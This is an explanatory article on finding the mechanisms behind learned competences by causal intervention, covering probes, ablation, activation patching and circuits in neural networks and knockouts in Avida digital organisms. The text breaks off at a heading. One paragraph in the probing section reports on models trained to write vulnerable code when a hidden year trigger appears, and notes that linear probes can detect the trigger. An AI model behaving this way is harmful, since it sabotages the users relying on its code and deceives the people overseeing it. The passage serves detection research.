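# Finding the mechanism behind a learned competence by causal intervention

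## From a competence to its mechanism in four steps

A learned competence is something a system reliably does on new inputs although nobody programmed it to do so. Engineers who train a neural network choose its architecture and a procedure that adjusts its numerical parameters to improve its outputs on a large set of examples, but they do not choose what the parameters end up computing. Similarly, when computer programs evolve by random mutation and selection, the experimenter decides what gives a program more offspring but does not write the instructions that achieve it. In both cases, nobody can say how the finished system works, even though every number or instruction inside it is open to inspection.

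The mechanism of a competence consists of the internal parts, and the interactions between them, that produce it. Researchers usually look for it in four steps. They establish that the competence is real, find internal states that correlate with it, change those states to see whether the behaviour changes too, and reduce the system to the smallest structure that still produces the behaviour. For neural networks, this search is called mechanistic interpretability. Biology has similar, older methods, such as lesion studies in neuroscience and gene knockouts in genetics.

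Good performance doesn't show which mechanism produces it, because many different computations can pass any finite set of tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that two models with the same outputs can run very different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) gives the example of CLIP, a model that learned to match images from the internet with their accompanying text. CLIP recognised objects well, but when researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, it classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this error. Researchers explained it by looking inside the model, where they found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

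The other worry is memorisation. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, treat it as the null hypothesis for any impressive performance, since large networks can store the answers to millions of randomly labelled examples in which there is no rule to learn. Access to the parameters does not settle the matter, because one could write out a language model as a single formula and still not know why it answered "Paris".

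### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the results and applies a fixed non-linear function. Its output for a given input is called its activation. The activations of larger parts of the network are lists of numbers, or vectors.

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, for how well that token would continue the text, and a standard function turns the logits into probabilities. Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling, layer $\ell$ changes the stream $h$ as follows:

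$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention term has been added. The attention term is a sum over several attention heads. For every position, each head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the stream. Heads are thus the parts that move information from one word to another. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms each position separately. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all.

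Because the contributions are summed, a researcher can remove or replace one head's contribution and let the rest of the network run as usual. A component is any part that allows this, whether a head, a neuron, a connection, a whole layer, a direction in the space of activations, or, in an evolved program, a single instruction.

### Step one: a behavioural test with controls

A behavioural test can show whether a system has the competence on inputs outside its training data, provided the test rules out simpler explanations. The test items must be new, which is harder to guarantee than it sounds. Barez and colleagues report that even one copy of a benchmark in the training text can inflate the score. The items should also distinguish the competence from shortcuts that usually give the same answer. Comparing the system with one that lacks the training helps show that the competence is learned.

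Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) made such a comparison in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, though they studied a bias rather than a skill. They gave GPT-2 models openings such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". Then they replaced "nurse" with "man" and recorded the relative change in that ratio. Over 2,873 openings, with the direction reversed for professions such as "doctor", the average change was about 112 in GPT-2 small. It was 0.12 in a network of the same architecture with random weights, so the behaviour comes from training rather than from the architecture alone.

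If a system passes a test, we can conclude that it shows the behaviour on inputs of the kind tested. A failure supports a weaker conclusion than people tend to assume, because a system can have a capability that the test doesn't bring out.

### Step two: a probe

The next step is to check whether the network's activations contain the information that the competence seems to require. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier that is often a logistic regression, to predict a chosen property from the activations, such as whether a noun is plural. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain that information in a form that a simple method can recover.

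Decoding information from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, one could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. An input likewise leaves traces all over a network, and many of them may not affect the output.

A probe can also learn to compute a feature itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recall that many early probes appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, so probes need their own controls. Millière and Buckner adopt the mainstream philosophical view that an activation pattern represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the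 task, and can misrepresent the feature. Ordinary probing provides evidence about only the first of these conditions.

That is enough for some purposes. Researchers have trained models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024, which acts as a hidden trigger. Linear probes can detect almost perfectly whether the trigger is active, which is all an alarm requires. But they don't explain how the trigger produces the bad code, only where to look for the mechanism.

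### Step three: an intervention

To test whether a model uses the information present in an activation, researchers change the activation and observe the output. This method is based on the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation. In Millière and Buckner's summary, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability distribution of Y, while all other variables in the system stay fixed. For example, a falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause rain. The test also captures the asymmetry of causation, which correlation lacks. If X causes Y but Y does not cause X, changing Y does not change X.

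Philosophers of mechanism, notably Carl Craver, apply this idea to the parts of complex systems. They hold that explaining a capacity of the brain means identifying the parts responsible, what each part does, and how their organisation gives rise to the capacity. Researchers often then analyse each part in the same way. They can learn what a part contributes by altering it alone, for example with a drug that targets a single receptor, a gene knockout, or light pulses that activate genetically modified neurons.

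Networks are much better subjects for such experiments than brains, because a researcher can run the same sentence through the same network twice, changing a single activation the second time. A doctor sees only one of the two outcomes for each patient, who either gets the drug or doesn't.

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. Something has to take the place of the missing activation, and the choice matters:

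- Zero ablation writes in zeros. Zero is not a neutral value for most components, so a failure afterwards may mean only that later layers received an input unlike anything they normally get.
- Mean ablation writes in the component's average over a dataset. This removes whatever varied with the input and keeps the rest. The average can still be an impossible state. If the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, their mean is the centre, where they never are.
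- Resampled ablation writes in the activation that the component had on a different input.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument that activations should be replaced with values from other inputs, because zeros and means push the network too far from states it could actually reach.

Activation patching is resampling from a carefully chosen prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the advantage with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The activations reflect that the text is English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component may damage any of this information. If the researcher instead copies in the component's activation from "The Louvre is in", only the landmark differs, and a shift from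 "Rome" towards "Paris" shows that the component carries information about the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence would pick out the components that track language. However, patching finds only what differs between the two prompts, so it misses any component that does essential work identically on both.

### Total and indirect effect

The measure comes from causal mediation analysis. In its stock example, a drug gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin. In a network, the change of input corresponds to the drug and a component corresponds to the aspirin.

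Let $y(x)$ be a number that summarises the output on input $x$, let $x'$ be the contrasting input, and let $z(x')$ be the activation of component $Z$ on $x'$. With the sign chosen so that a fall in $y$ counts as negative, the definitions that Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, use come to this:

$$\text{total effect} = y(x') - y(x)$$

$$\text{indirect effect through } Z = y\big(x;\, Z \leftarrow z(x')\big) - y(x)$$

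The arrow marks an intervention in which the network runs on $x$, but with $Z$ set to $z(x')$, its value on $x'$. An ablation instead sets $Z$ to zero or a mean.

Vig and colleagues divide both quantities by the baseline $y(x)$, because their ratios vary widely from sentence to sentence. In their worked example, after "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the figures are 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, a ratio of 13.1. The relative total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To get the indirect effect through a neuron, they leave "nurse" in the sentence and set only that neuron to the value it has for "man".

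The choice of $y$ matters because a component that adds 2 to a token's logit may raise that token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on what the rest of the network contributes. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore trust the logit difference most, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one.

### Necessity, sufficiency and two kinds of gate

Patching can go in either direction between a run on a clean input, where the behaviour appears, and a run on a contrasting, corrupted input. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the component was necessary for it in that run. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, the component was sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric, using hypothetical circuits built on OR and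 AND as examples.

Their point comes out sharply in systems that behave identically. Let the input x be 0 or 1, and let two internal parts, a and b, both copy x. Suppose the output is "a OR b" in one system and "a AND b" in another. In a further system the output is just a, and b connects to nothing. All of them output 1 when x is 1 and 0 when x is 0, so no behavioural test can tell them apart. Probes cannot either, since a and b match the input perfectly in every case. Only interventions separate them:

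| Experiment | a OR b | a AND b | a only |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, no intervention | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 1, set a to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 1, set b to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x = 1, set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 0, no intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 0, set a to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x = 0, set b to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 0, set both to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the OR system, ablating either a or b alone changes nothing because the other part still supplies a 1. Ablating both destroys the behaviour. Switching x from 1 to 0 has a total effect of −1, but the indirect effect through each part is 0, so a researcher who ablated one part at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Denoising corrects this mistake because restoring either part alone brings the output back, which shows that each is sufficient even though neither is necessary.

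AND gives the opposite result. Ablating either part destroys the behaviour, and restoring only one part does not bring it back, so each part is necessary but not sufficient. The two indirect effects are −1 each and sum to −2, twice the total effect, so indirect effects can't always be read as shares of a whole.

Philosophers call the OR case overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) retells the standard example, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock alone would have shattered it. Under David Lewis's counterfactual test, the shattering depends on a throw only if the bottle would have stayed whole without it. The other rock would still have shattered the bottle, so the shattering depends on neither throw. Woodward's definition handles this case better because it lets the experimenter choose the values at which to hold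 the other variables. When b is held at 0, changing a changes the output. Ablating a alone leaves b at 1, whereas the corrupted run used in denoising holds b at 0.

Preemption is a closely related case, in which one cause keeps another from acting. Billy's rock does the damage only if Suzy's fails to arrive. Something similar happens in language models when a researcher ablates one component and others compensate, which is called self-repair. The compensation is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which it made up about 70 per cent of the lost contribution, so the ablated component's effect was still detectable, but the component looked much less important than it was.

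Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated strict overdetermination in a large language model, and that parallel causes generally add to one another, in which case each leaves a measurable trace. This fits the results of Vig and colleagues, who found that the summed indirect effects of single attention heads differed from the effect of changing all heads at once by at most 11.3 per cent. But those results cover one behaviour in a few models, and Mueller worries that some kinds of feature are redundant more often than others, which would make the omissions systematic. Testing every combination is infeasible, since the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Mueller recommends both removing each component's activation where it is active and injecting it where it is not.

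Sufficiency in the denoising sense is also weaker than the word suggests. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one later neuron, which turns the combination into the answer. Restoring the neuron's clean activation is enough to restore the behaviour, because that activation already includes the head's effect. Denoising therefore finds only a cross-section of the mechanism, and noising is needed to find the head.

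### Step four: reduction to a minimal structure

In the last step, researchers go from a list of components that matter to a proposed mechanism. They propose a circuit, which is a subset of components and connections, and test whether it can do the job by itself. They leave the circuit intact and replace everything outside it, typically with activations from corrupted inputs. Faithfulness is the degree to which the circuit alone then reproduces the behaviour of the whole system. Minimality also requires that every part of the circuit is needed. Many studies test only faithfulness, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, so they show that a set of components is enough but not that it is the smallest such set.

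The reduction can be large. On sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, Vig and colleagues found that changing 10 well-chosen heads of GPT-2 small had as much effect on the model's bias as changing all 144. Usually, though, a smaller circuit recovers less of the behaviour. A circuit that recovers 80 per cent of the behaviour with 1 per cent of the components is arguably better than one that recovers 90 per cent with 10 per cent. Barez and colleagues say that a typical circuit explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour, and that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once.

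In the OR system, part a alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and so does part b alone, so there are two minimal circuits and no fact about which is the right one. Each circuit leaves out a part that can also produce the behaviour, so minimality can work against a complete account. Someone who settled on a would wrongly predict that ablating a in the full system destroys the behaviour, when b would still produce it.

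Pruning components by their effect on the final output can also remove some that help build an important intermediate result. Mueller gives the analogy of a hiker who ducks to avoid a rolling boulder and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would have lived without it. Similarly, ablating one of these components may barely change the output. Mueller would keep at least some of them, because without them we cannot explain where the intermediate result comes from.

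The circuit that remains after pruning has been shown to work only on the inputs researchers tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, considers the evidence for a circuit strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples. Researchers can use causal abstraction to test the further claim that the circuit carries out a particular algorithm.

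In an early study of image recognition, Chris Olah and colleagues checked their explanation more thoroughly than most studies do. They traced how InceptionV1, an image classifier, detects curves, and identified a circuit of about 50,000 parameters across five early layers. They used artificial images to test whether its neurons responded only to particular curved objects, and found that they responded to curves regardless of colour or fill. One of the researchers then designed a curve detector with the same structure, setting every weight by hand, and its responses to the same images were very similar to the original's. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, meaning one that a false account of the circuit would very probably have failed.

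## Digital organisms that evolve a logic function

Evolved computer programs are a convenient first case because each part of the mechanism is a single instruction that a researcher can read, remove or put back. Avida is a software platform in which such programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created it in 1993 at the California Institute of Technology, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to follow the evolution of a logic function that nobody had written into the programs, and then examined the parts of the evolved programs.

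### How Avida works

An organism in Avida is a circular list of instructions, its genome, running on a simulated processor with three registers and two stacks for storing numbers. Most of the 26 possible instructions do something simple, such as adding two numbers or jumping to another place in the genome. A few copy the genome, one instruction at a time, into memory that becomes the offspring. In the 2003 experiments, each copied instruction had a 0.25 per cent chance of changing into another one, and each copied genome had a 5 per cent chance of gaining an instruction and the same chance of losing one. The world held 3,600 organisms and every birth displaced one of them, so organisms that copied themselves faster left more descendants.

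Every population started from identical copies of a hand-written ancestor with 50 instructions. Fifteen of these handled replication and the other 35 were fillers that did nothing. The ancestor could not perform any logic function, but organisms that evolved one got more energy, which let them execute their instructions faster. To earn the reward, an organism had to read in strings of 32 bits and output a string that was correct at all 32 positions. Each function paid once per lifetime:

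| Function | Output bit is 1 where | Fewest nand operations | Energy multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | A is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | A and B are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | A and B are both 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | A is 1 or B is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | A is 1 or B is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | A is 1 and B is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | A and B are both 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | A and B differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | A and B are equal | 5 | 32 |

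The only logic operation among the 26 instructions is nand, so organisms have to build everything else from it. EQU, short for "equals", is the hardest of the nine. An exhaustive search proved that it takes at least five nand operations. The shortest program that Lenski and colleagues managed to write by hand, which they print in their *Supplementary Information* (2003), computes it from inputs X and Y like this:

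$$
\begin{aligned}
c_1 &= X \text{ nand } Y \\
c_2 &= Y \text{ nand } c_1 = X \text{ or (not } Y) \\
c_3 &= X \text{ nand } c_1 = Y \text{ or (not } X) \\
c_4 &= c_2 \text{ nand } c_3 = X \text{ xor } Y \\
c_5 &= c_4 \text{ nand } c_4 = X \text{ equ } Y
\end{aligned}
$$

The program has 19 instructions. Five are nands, and the other 14 read the inputs, move intermediate results between the registers and the stack, and output the answer. Nobody had proved that 19 was the minimum.

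### Where EQU evolved

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. Passing the test by luck is very unlikely, because a random 32-bit string has about a one in four billion chance of being correct in every bit.

Lenski and colleagues also rewarded EQU alone in 50 further populations. It never evolved, even though these populations tried out more genomes on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). When they withheld the reward for only one or two of the simpler functions, in 36 combinations, EQU still appeared in 124 of 360 populations. So evolution needed some simpler functions to build on, but no particular one. Lenski and colleagues defend rewarding useful intermediate steps, which a critic could call biasing the experiment, on the grounds that evolutionary theory requires such steps. The results give a reason to expect that the mechanism behind EQU partly uses machinery that evolved for something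 else.

### Knocking out one instruction at a time

Lenski and colleagues chose one of the 23 populations and traced the ancestry of its most common final genome. EQU first appeared at step 111 of this lineage, counting only generations in which the offspring differed genetically from its parent. The organism at that step had 60 instructions. Without needing a probe, the researchers replaced each instruction in turn with a null instruction, which occupies the same position but does nothing, and recorded which functions the organism could still perform.

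Replacing any one of 35 of the 60 instructions eliminated EQU. A single mutation had produced the function by changing an input-output instruction into one that pushes a number onto a stack. A search only for the change that switched EQU on would have found that one instruction and missed at least 34 others that EQU depended on.

The researchers arranged the results in an array with a row for each instruction and a column for replication and for each logic function. Each cell shows whether knocking out the instruction destroyed the function, made no difference, or created the function where the organism had lacked it. A column shows which instructions a function requires, and a row shows everything an instruction contributes to. This organism performed five simpler functions besides EQU. Of the 35 instructions that EQU required, 22 were also necessary for at least one of the simpler functions,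 and three were essential for replication.

Some overlap is inevitable because every logic function has to read inputs and output a result. The history of the instructions is better evidence that EQU was built from older parts. Of the 35 instructions, 27 had evolved since the ancestor, and 26 of those were in place before any organism in the lineage performed EQU. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU also eliminated one or more simpler functions.

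### Undoing a mutation

In the case study, the mutation at step 110, just before EQU appeared, changed a filler instruction into get-head, which writes a position in the genome into a register. The organism lost NAND, and its fitness (expected rate of reproduction) fell to 0.49 of its parent's. Only two individuals ever had this genome. At step 111, a descendant gained EQU and lost AND, which multiplied its fitness by 32/4, or 8.

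Avida organisms reproduce asexually and inherit the whole genome together, so a harmful mutation can spread without contributing anything, by hitchhiking on a beneficial one that happens to arise in the same genome. The order of events therefore could not show whether the step-110 mutation was a prerequisite for EQU or only a hitchhiker. To find out, Lenski and colleagues took the genome that first performed EQU and reversed only that mutation. EQU disappeared, so the mutation was a prerequisite in that genome.

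Across the 23 populations, five of the mutations that came one step before EQU were harmful when they arose. Reversing them eliminated EQU in three cases but not in the other two, as expected if those two mutations were passengers.

Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, a commentary on the experiment, find the result less surprising than it looks. Suppose a harmful mutation arises at rate $\mu_1$ and reduces fitness by a fraction $s$. It lasts about $1/s$ generations before selection removes it. If a second mutation that turns the pair into an advantage arises at rate $\mu_2$, such pairs become established at a rate of roughly

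$$\frac{\mu_1 \mu_2}{s}$$

With $s$ near one half, as at step 110, the second mutation has about two generations to occur. This happens at an appreciable rate in Avida because mutations are frequent there. In most real organisms the mutation rate per site is much lower, and Barton and Zuidema would expect such pairs of mutations to be unlikely.

In Avida, at least, harmful mutations matter to later evolution. In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) followed 50 populations and undid every harmful mutation on the lineages leading to the most successful genomes. Covert reports in a blog post on the work that 36 of these mutations proved beneficial in combination with later ones, and that 11 were necessary for the population's further evolution. When the researchers blocked all harmful mutations, populations ended up with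 much lower fitness.

Reversing a mutation tests whether the finished mechanism needs it, but not whether the competence would have evolved anyway by another route, and EQU clearly had many. To test that, researchers restart evolution from different points in a lineage and count how often the competence evolves again. Ferguson and Ofria (2023), in *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, studied organisms that learn during their lifetime which cue means "turn left". They ran 50 new populations from each genome they tested. In one lineage, a single mutation raised the share of populations that evolved learning by 64 percentage points. The mutation was harmful when it arose and wiped out the partial learning the organisms already had, and full learning appeared only 26 steps later.

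Two mutations sometimes arise in the same step, and replays alone cannot separate their effects. Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, recommend building genomes with only one of the two mutations each and starting further populations from those. The chance of success may also change without a mutation in the winning lineage. In one of their populations, which evolved programs to classify a number as small, large or neither, the chance of eventual success rose from 1 to 40 per cent within a generation, while the best program's score stayed the same and the dominant lineage did not mutate.

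### The genome that seemed to need only 17 instructions

Lenski and colleagues repeated the knockouts on the first EQU-performing genome from each of the 23 populations. By this count, the genomes needed between 17 and 43 instructions for EQU, with a median of 28. The count of 17 was too low, because that genome was partly redundant and knocking out one instruction at a time did not reveal everything it used. They had examined it further because their shortest hand-written program used 19 instructions, and a count of 17 could have meant that evolution had found a shorter one.

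Knocking out instructions one at a time can undercount those that contribute to EQU. Suppose EQU takes 19 instructions and two of them have working duplicates elsewhere in the genome. Knocking out either copy of a duplicated instruction changes nothing, because the other copy still works. The experimenter counts 17 required instructions, although 21 can contribute. Each duplicated pair acts as an OR gate, and self-repair in language models can hide components in a similar way.

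Any instruction whose loss destroys EQU is involved, but others may be too, so Lenski and colleagues call their counts minimum estimates. The case study's count of 35 instructions is also a minimum. Lenski and colleagues could tell that a count of 17 was too low because they had a hand-written program to compare it with. If a genome had 30 required instructions and three more hidden by redundancy, a count of 30 would have looked reasonable.

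One remedy is to knock out several instructions together, as researchers have also done with evolved foraging agents. Testing every combination is as infeasible here as with attention heads, since 60 instructions have about 10¹⁸ subsets. *Methods to Estimate Cryptic Sequence Complexity* (Moreno, 2024) instead proposes removing sites from a genome until no more can be removed without a detectable loss of fitness, and repeating this to obtain several different minimal "skeletons". Only one member of a redundant set remains in each skeleton, so each member is missing from most skeletons. Knocking out the remaining member does severe damage because its backups are gone. Sites with both properties are probably redundant.

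Moreno tested the method on an artificial genome of 4,000 sites whose effects were known in advance, and it identified 80 of the 94 redundant sites. A related method for sites whose individual effects are too small to detect did worse, estimating 30 when there were 50. These genomes were much simpler than evolved programs, and the tests left out the random variation that affects fitness measurements in richer simulations, so the error rates could well be higher in practice.

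### Reading the code of a step counter

Even a complete list of required instructions would not show what each one does. Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013), in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior*, worked this out for another Avida organism by following its program instruction by instruction. They had rewarded organisms for following a winding path and penalised steps off it. An organism can find out what is in a cell only by moving into it, so they assumed that the best strategy was to overshoot the end of the path by one cell and stop. But in one of 50 populations, an organism evolved that, on paths with right turns, turned round before leaving the path and collected the full reward.

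The researchers then lengthened a right-turn path, and the organism turned back before reaching the new end. It was evidently measuring distance. The code responsible is a loop of 16 instructions, at positions 117 to 132 of a 185-instruction genome. Each pass through the loop begins with a turn of 45 degrees to the right. The organism then reads the cue in its current cell as a number and skips that many instructions:

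- On a straight stretch the cue is 0 and nothing is skipped. The next instruction turns the organism back to the left, and it steps forward.
- At a right turn the cue is 2. The organism skips the left turn, so it keeps its new direction and steps forward.
- At a left turn the cue is 4. The organism skips the step as well and rotates on the spot.

At the end of each pass through the loop, an instruction called inc adds 1 to a counter, and the program compares the counter with a limit. On right-turn paths the limit is 128, and the organism leaves the loop after 127 steps. All the right-turn paths it evolved on had 127 steps after the third turn. On left-turn paths the same loop counts rotations, with a limit of 4.

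Grabowski and colleagues also knocked out the 16 instructions one at a time. Six were necessary on both kinds of path, six only on right-turn paths, two only on left-turn paths, and two on neither. The inc instruction appeared necessary only on left-turn paths, even though the step counting happens on right-turn paths. Execution traces showed why. Without inc, an organism on a left-turn path never leaves the loop, so it never replicates and earns nothing. On a right-turn path, the counter stays at 0, a cue of 0 matches it, and the loop ends by accident. The organism misses a turn and wanders off the path, but it still replicates, at a much lower rate. The knockout table was therefore misleading about inc, because an organism could pass the test even when it followed paths badly.

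The limit of 128 comes from the get-head instruction, which writes its own position in the genome, 128, into the register that holds the limit. The loop had reached its final form by about generation 8,736, but organisms could not complete right-turn paths until around generation 9,625, when an insertion earlier in the genome moved get-head to that position. The same 16 instructions would produce a different limit if they were run at another address, so step counting also depends on the length of the code before them. For the same reason, the null instruction was a better knockout than a deletion, which would have shifted every later instruction by one place.

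Traces also helped to identify behaviour that only looked like good generalisation. The organism walked to the end of a long right-turn path that it had never met, but it did so because the counter never ended the loop. The early turns did not match the pattern it had evolved with, and it kept walking without ever replicating.

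## Evolved agents that forage and play Space Invaders

Evolution can also set the connection weights of a neural network. Such a network has no instructions to read, so researchers have to work out its mechanism from recordings and ablations. Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (1999), in *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, did this for networks that steer simulated foragers. They found that a single neuron switches successful foragers between two kinds of behaviour.

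### A neuron that switches behaviour

Each forager lives for 150 steps on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The 250 items of poison are scattered over the whole grid, while the 30 items of food are all in a 10 by 10 zone in one corner. An agent's score is the food it eats minus the poison it eats, divided by 30. It senses its own cell and three cells ahead, but these sensors respond to food and poison in the same way. A smell sensor distinguishes the two only when the agent stands on the item, and gives random readings elsewhere. The agent has to stand still for a step to eat.

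The controlling network has 15 to 50 neurons, and all except the sensory ones are either on or off. It is recurrent, so activity at one step can affect the next. In each generation of 100 agents, the better scorers had more offspring, with mutations to the weights. Runs lasted 10,000 to 30,000 generations. In some populations, agents also had a sensor that gave their coordinates.

As a control, the researchers wrote the best memoryless program they could for the task and used reinforcement learning to train other agents, also without memory. Evolved agents with a position sensor roughly matched the hand-written program. Evolved agents without the sensor scored far higher than both the program and the trained agents, which suggested that they had evolved some form of memory.

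Successful agents explore until they find food and then graze. While exploring, they walk in straight lines and ignore items to the side. While grazing, they turn to inspect nearby items and stay in a small area. To find what controls the switch, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues clamped neurons, holding their activity at a fixed value. In each successful agent, clamping one particular neuron on produced exploration, and clamping it off produced grazing, wherever the agent was. They called it a command neuron, a term from biology. These are averages for one agent without a position sensor:

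| Command neuron | Steps to reach the food zone | Steps to return after leaving it | Share of nearby items it turns to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not clamped | 55.7 | 24.2 | 22.5% |
| Clamped on | 53.5 | 93.7 | 17.1% |
| Clamped off | 113.8 | 15.2 | 30.1% |

An agent that always explores finds the food as quickly as normal but takes almost four times as long to return to it after straying. An agent that always grazes returns as quickly as normal but takes longer to find the food in the first place.

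The command neuron responds to a fixed place only in agents with a position sensor, although recordings alone would suggest that it also does so in agents without one. In both kinds of agent, the neuron is mostly off inside the food zone and on outside it. When the researchers moved the food to the middle of the northern wall, the neuron stayed off in the old corner in agents with a position sensor, and their score fell almost to zero. In agents without the sensor, the region where it was off moved with the food.

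The second kind of neuron tracks how recently the agent ate. Eating switches it off. At each later step it has some chance of switching back on, and a strong connection to itself then keeps it on until the next meal. In the best agent, that chance was 51 per cent when the agent sensed a wall and 8 per cent otherwise. The randomness comes from the smell sensor and the scattered items, including the poison. When the researchers removed all the poison, the neuron became a poor measure of time since eating, and performance fell by 10 per cent.

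To test this account, they replaced the neuron with a random switch whose only parameters were those two probabilities, and left the rest of the network unchanged. With the best settings, the agent scored 0.39, compared with 0.42 for the best evolved agent. The two probabilities therefore account for most of the neuron's contribution to performance, although the real neuron's chance of switching on also varies in other ways that help a little.

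Biologists have found command neurons in crayfish, sea slugs and other animals, and Ruppin (2001), in *Evolutionary Autonomous Agents*, points out that some of them also respond to food. But biologists now think that several such neurons often work together, and some evolved agents fit this view. When the food zone was in the middle of the grid, they still switched between modes, but no single neuron was responsible for the switching.

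### Predicting the effect of several lesions

In one agent with an especially simple network, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues clamped each interneuron (a neuron that is neither a sensor nor a motor output) in turn to its average activity. Only clamping the command neuron changed the score significantly. But the other interneurons matter together, because their combined activity supplies the fluctuating input that switches the command neuron back on. Single ablations missed this joint effect, much as single knockouts had undercounted the instructions in the redundant Avida genome.

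The group's answer was to damage several neurons at once, in many combinations, and look for the importance scores that best predict the results. They called the method functional contribution analysis. An earlier version, which Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Who Does What?*, call the Performance Prediction Algorithm, shows how the fitting works. For a network of $N$ neurons, let $m_i$ be 1 if neuron $i$ is intact and 0 if it is lesioned, and let $p_m$ be the performance of the damaged network divided by that of the intact one. Each neuron gets a contribution $c_i$, with the absolute values adding up to 1. A function $f$, which can never decrease, turns the summed contributions of the intact neurons into a predicted performance. The best $c$ and $f$ minimise the average squared error over all $2^N$ combinations of lesions:

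$$E = \frac{1}{2^N}\sum_{m}\Big[f\Big(\sum_i m_i c_i\Big) - p_m\Big]^2$$

In practice the researchers run only some of the combinations. They start with random contributions, fit the best $f$ to them, adjust the contributions given that $f$, and repeat until the error stops falling. The function $f$ allows for damage whose effects aren't additive. For example, performance may hardly change until half the important neurons are gone and then collapse.

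They first tried the method on a network of 10 neurons they had built by hand with redundancy and feedback. Recordings of the neurons' activity suggested that neuron 9 was important, although it had no effect on performance. Lesioning one neuron at a time missed three neurons that were redundant with one another. The new method identified the role of every neuron after fitting to 64 of the 1,024 possible lesion combinations, and its predictions for 230 test combinations correlated with the actual results at 0.998. For three evolved foragers, the correlations were all above 0.99, and the method assigned the command neuron a high contribution each time. It assigned the motor neurons almost no contribution in an agent with a position sensor, but substantial contributions in two agents whose memory relied on feedback from those neurons.

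Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, found that functional contribution analysis predicted the effects of multiple lesions in evolved foragers significantly better than single lesions did. But good predictions don't guarantee that the contributions are right. For example, a system might output "a OR b", with performance measured by whether it outputs 1 when the input is 1. Contributions of 1/2 each fit perfectly if $f$ rises from 0 to 1 by the time the sum reaches 1/2. Contributions of 0.9 and 0.1 fit equally well if $f$ reaches 1 by the time the sum reaches 0.1, so the fit cannot determine how to divide the credit.

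### Dividing the credit with the Shapley value

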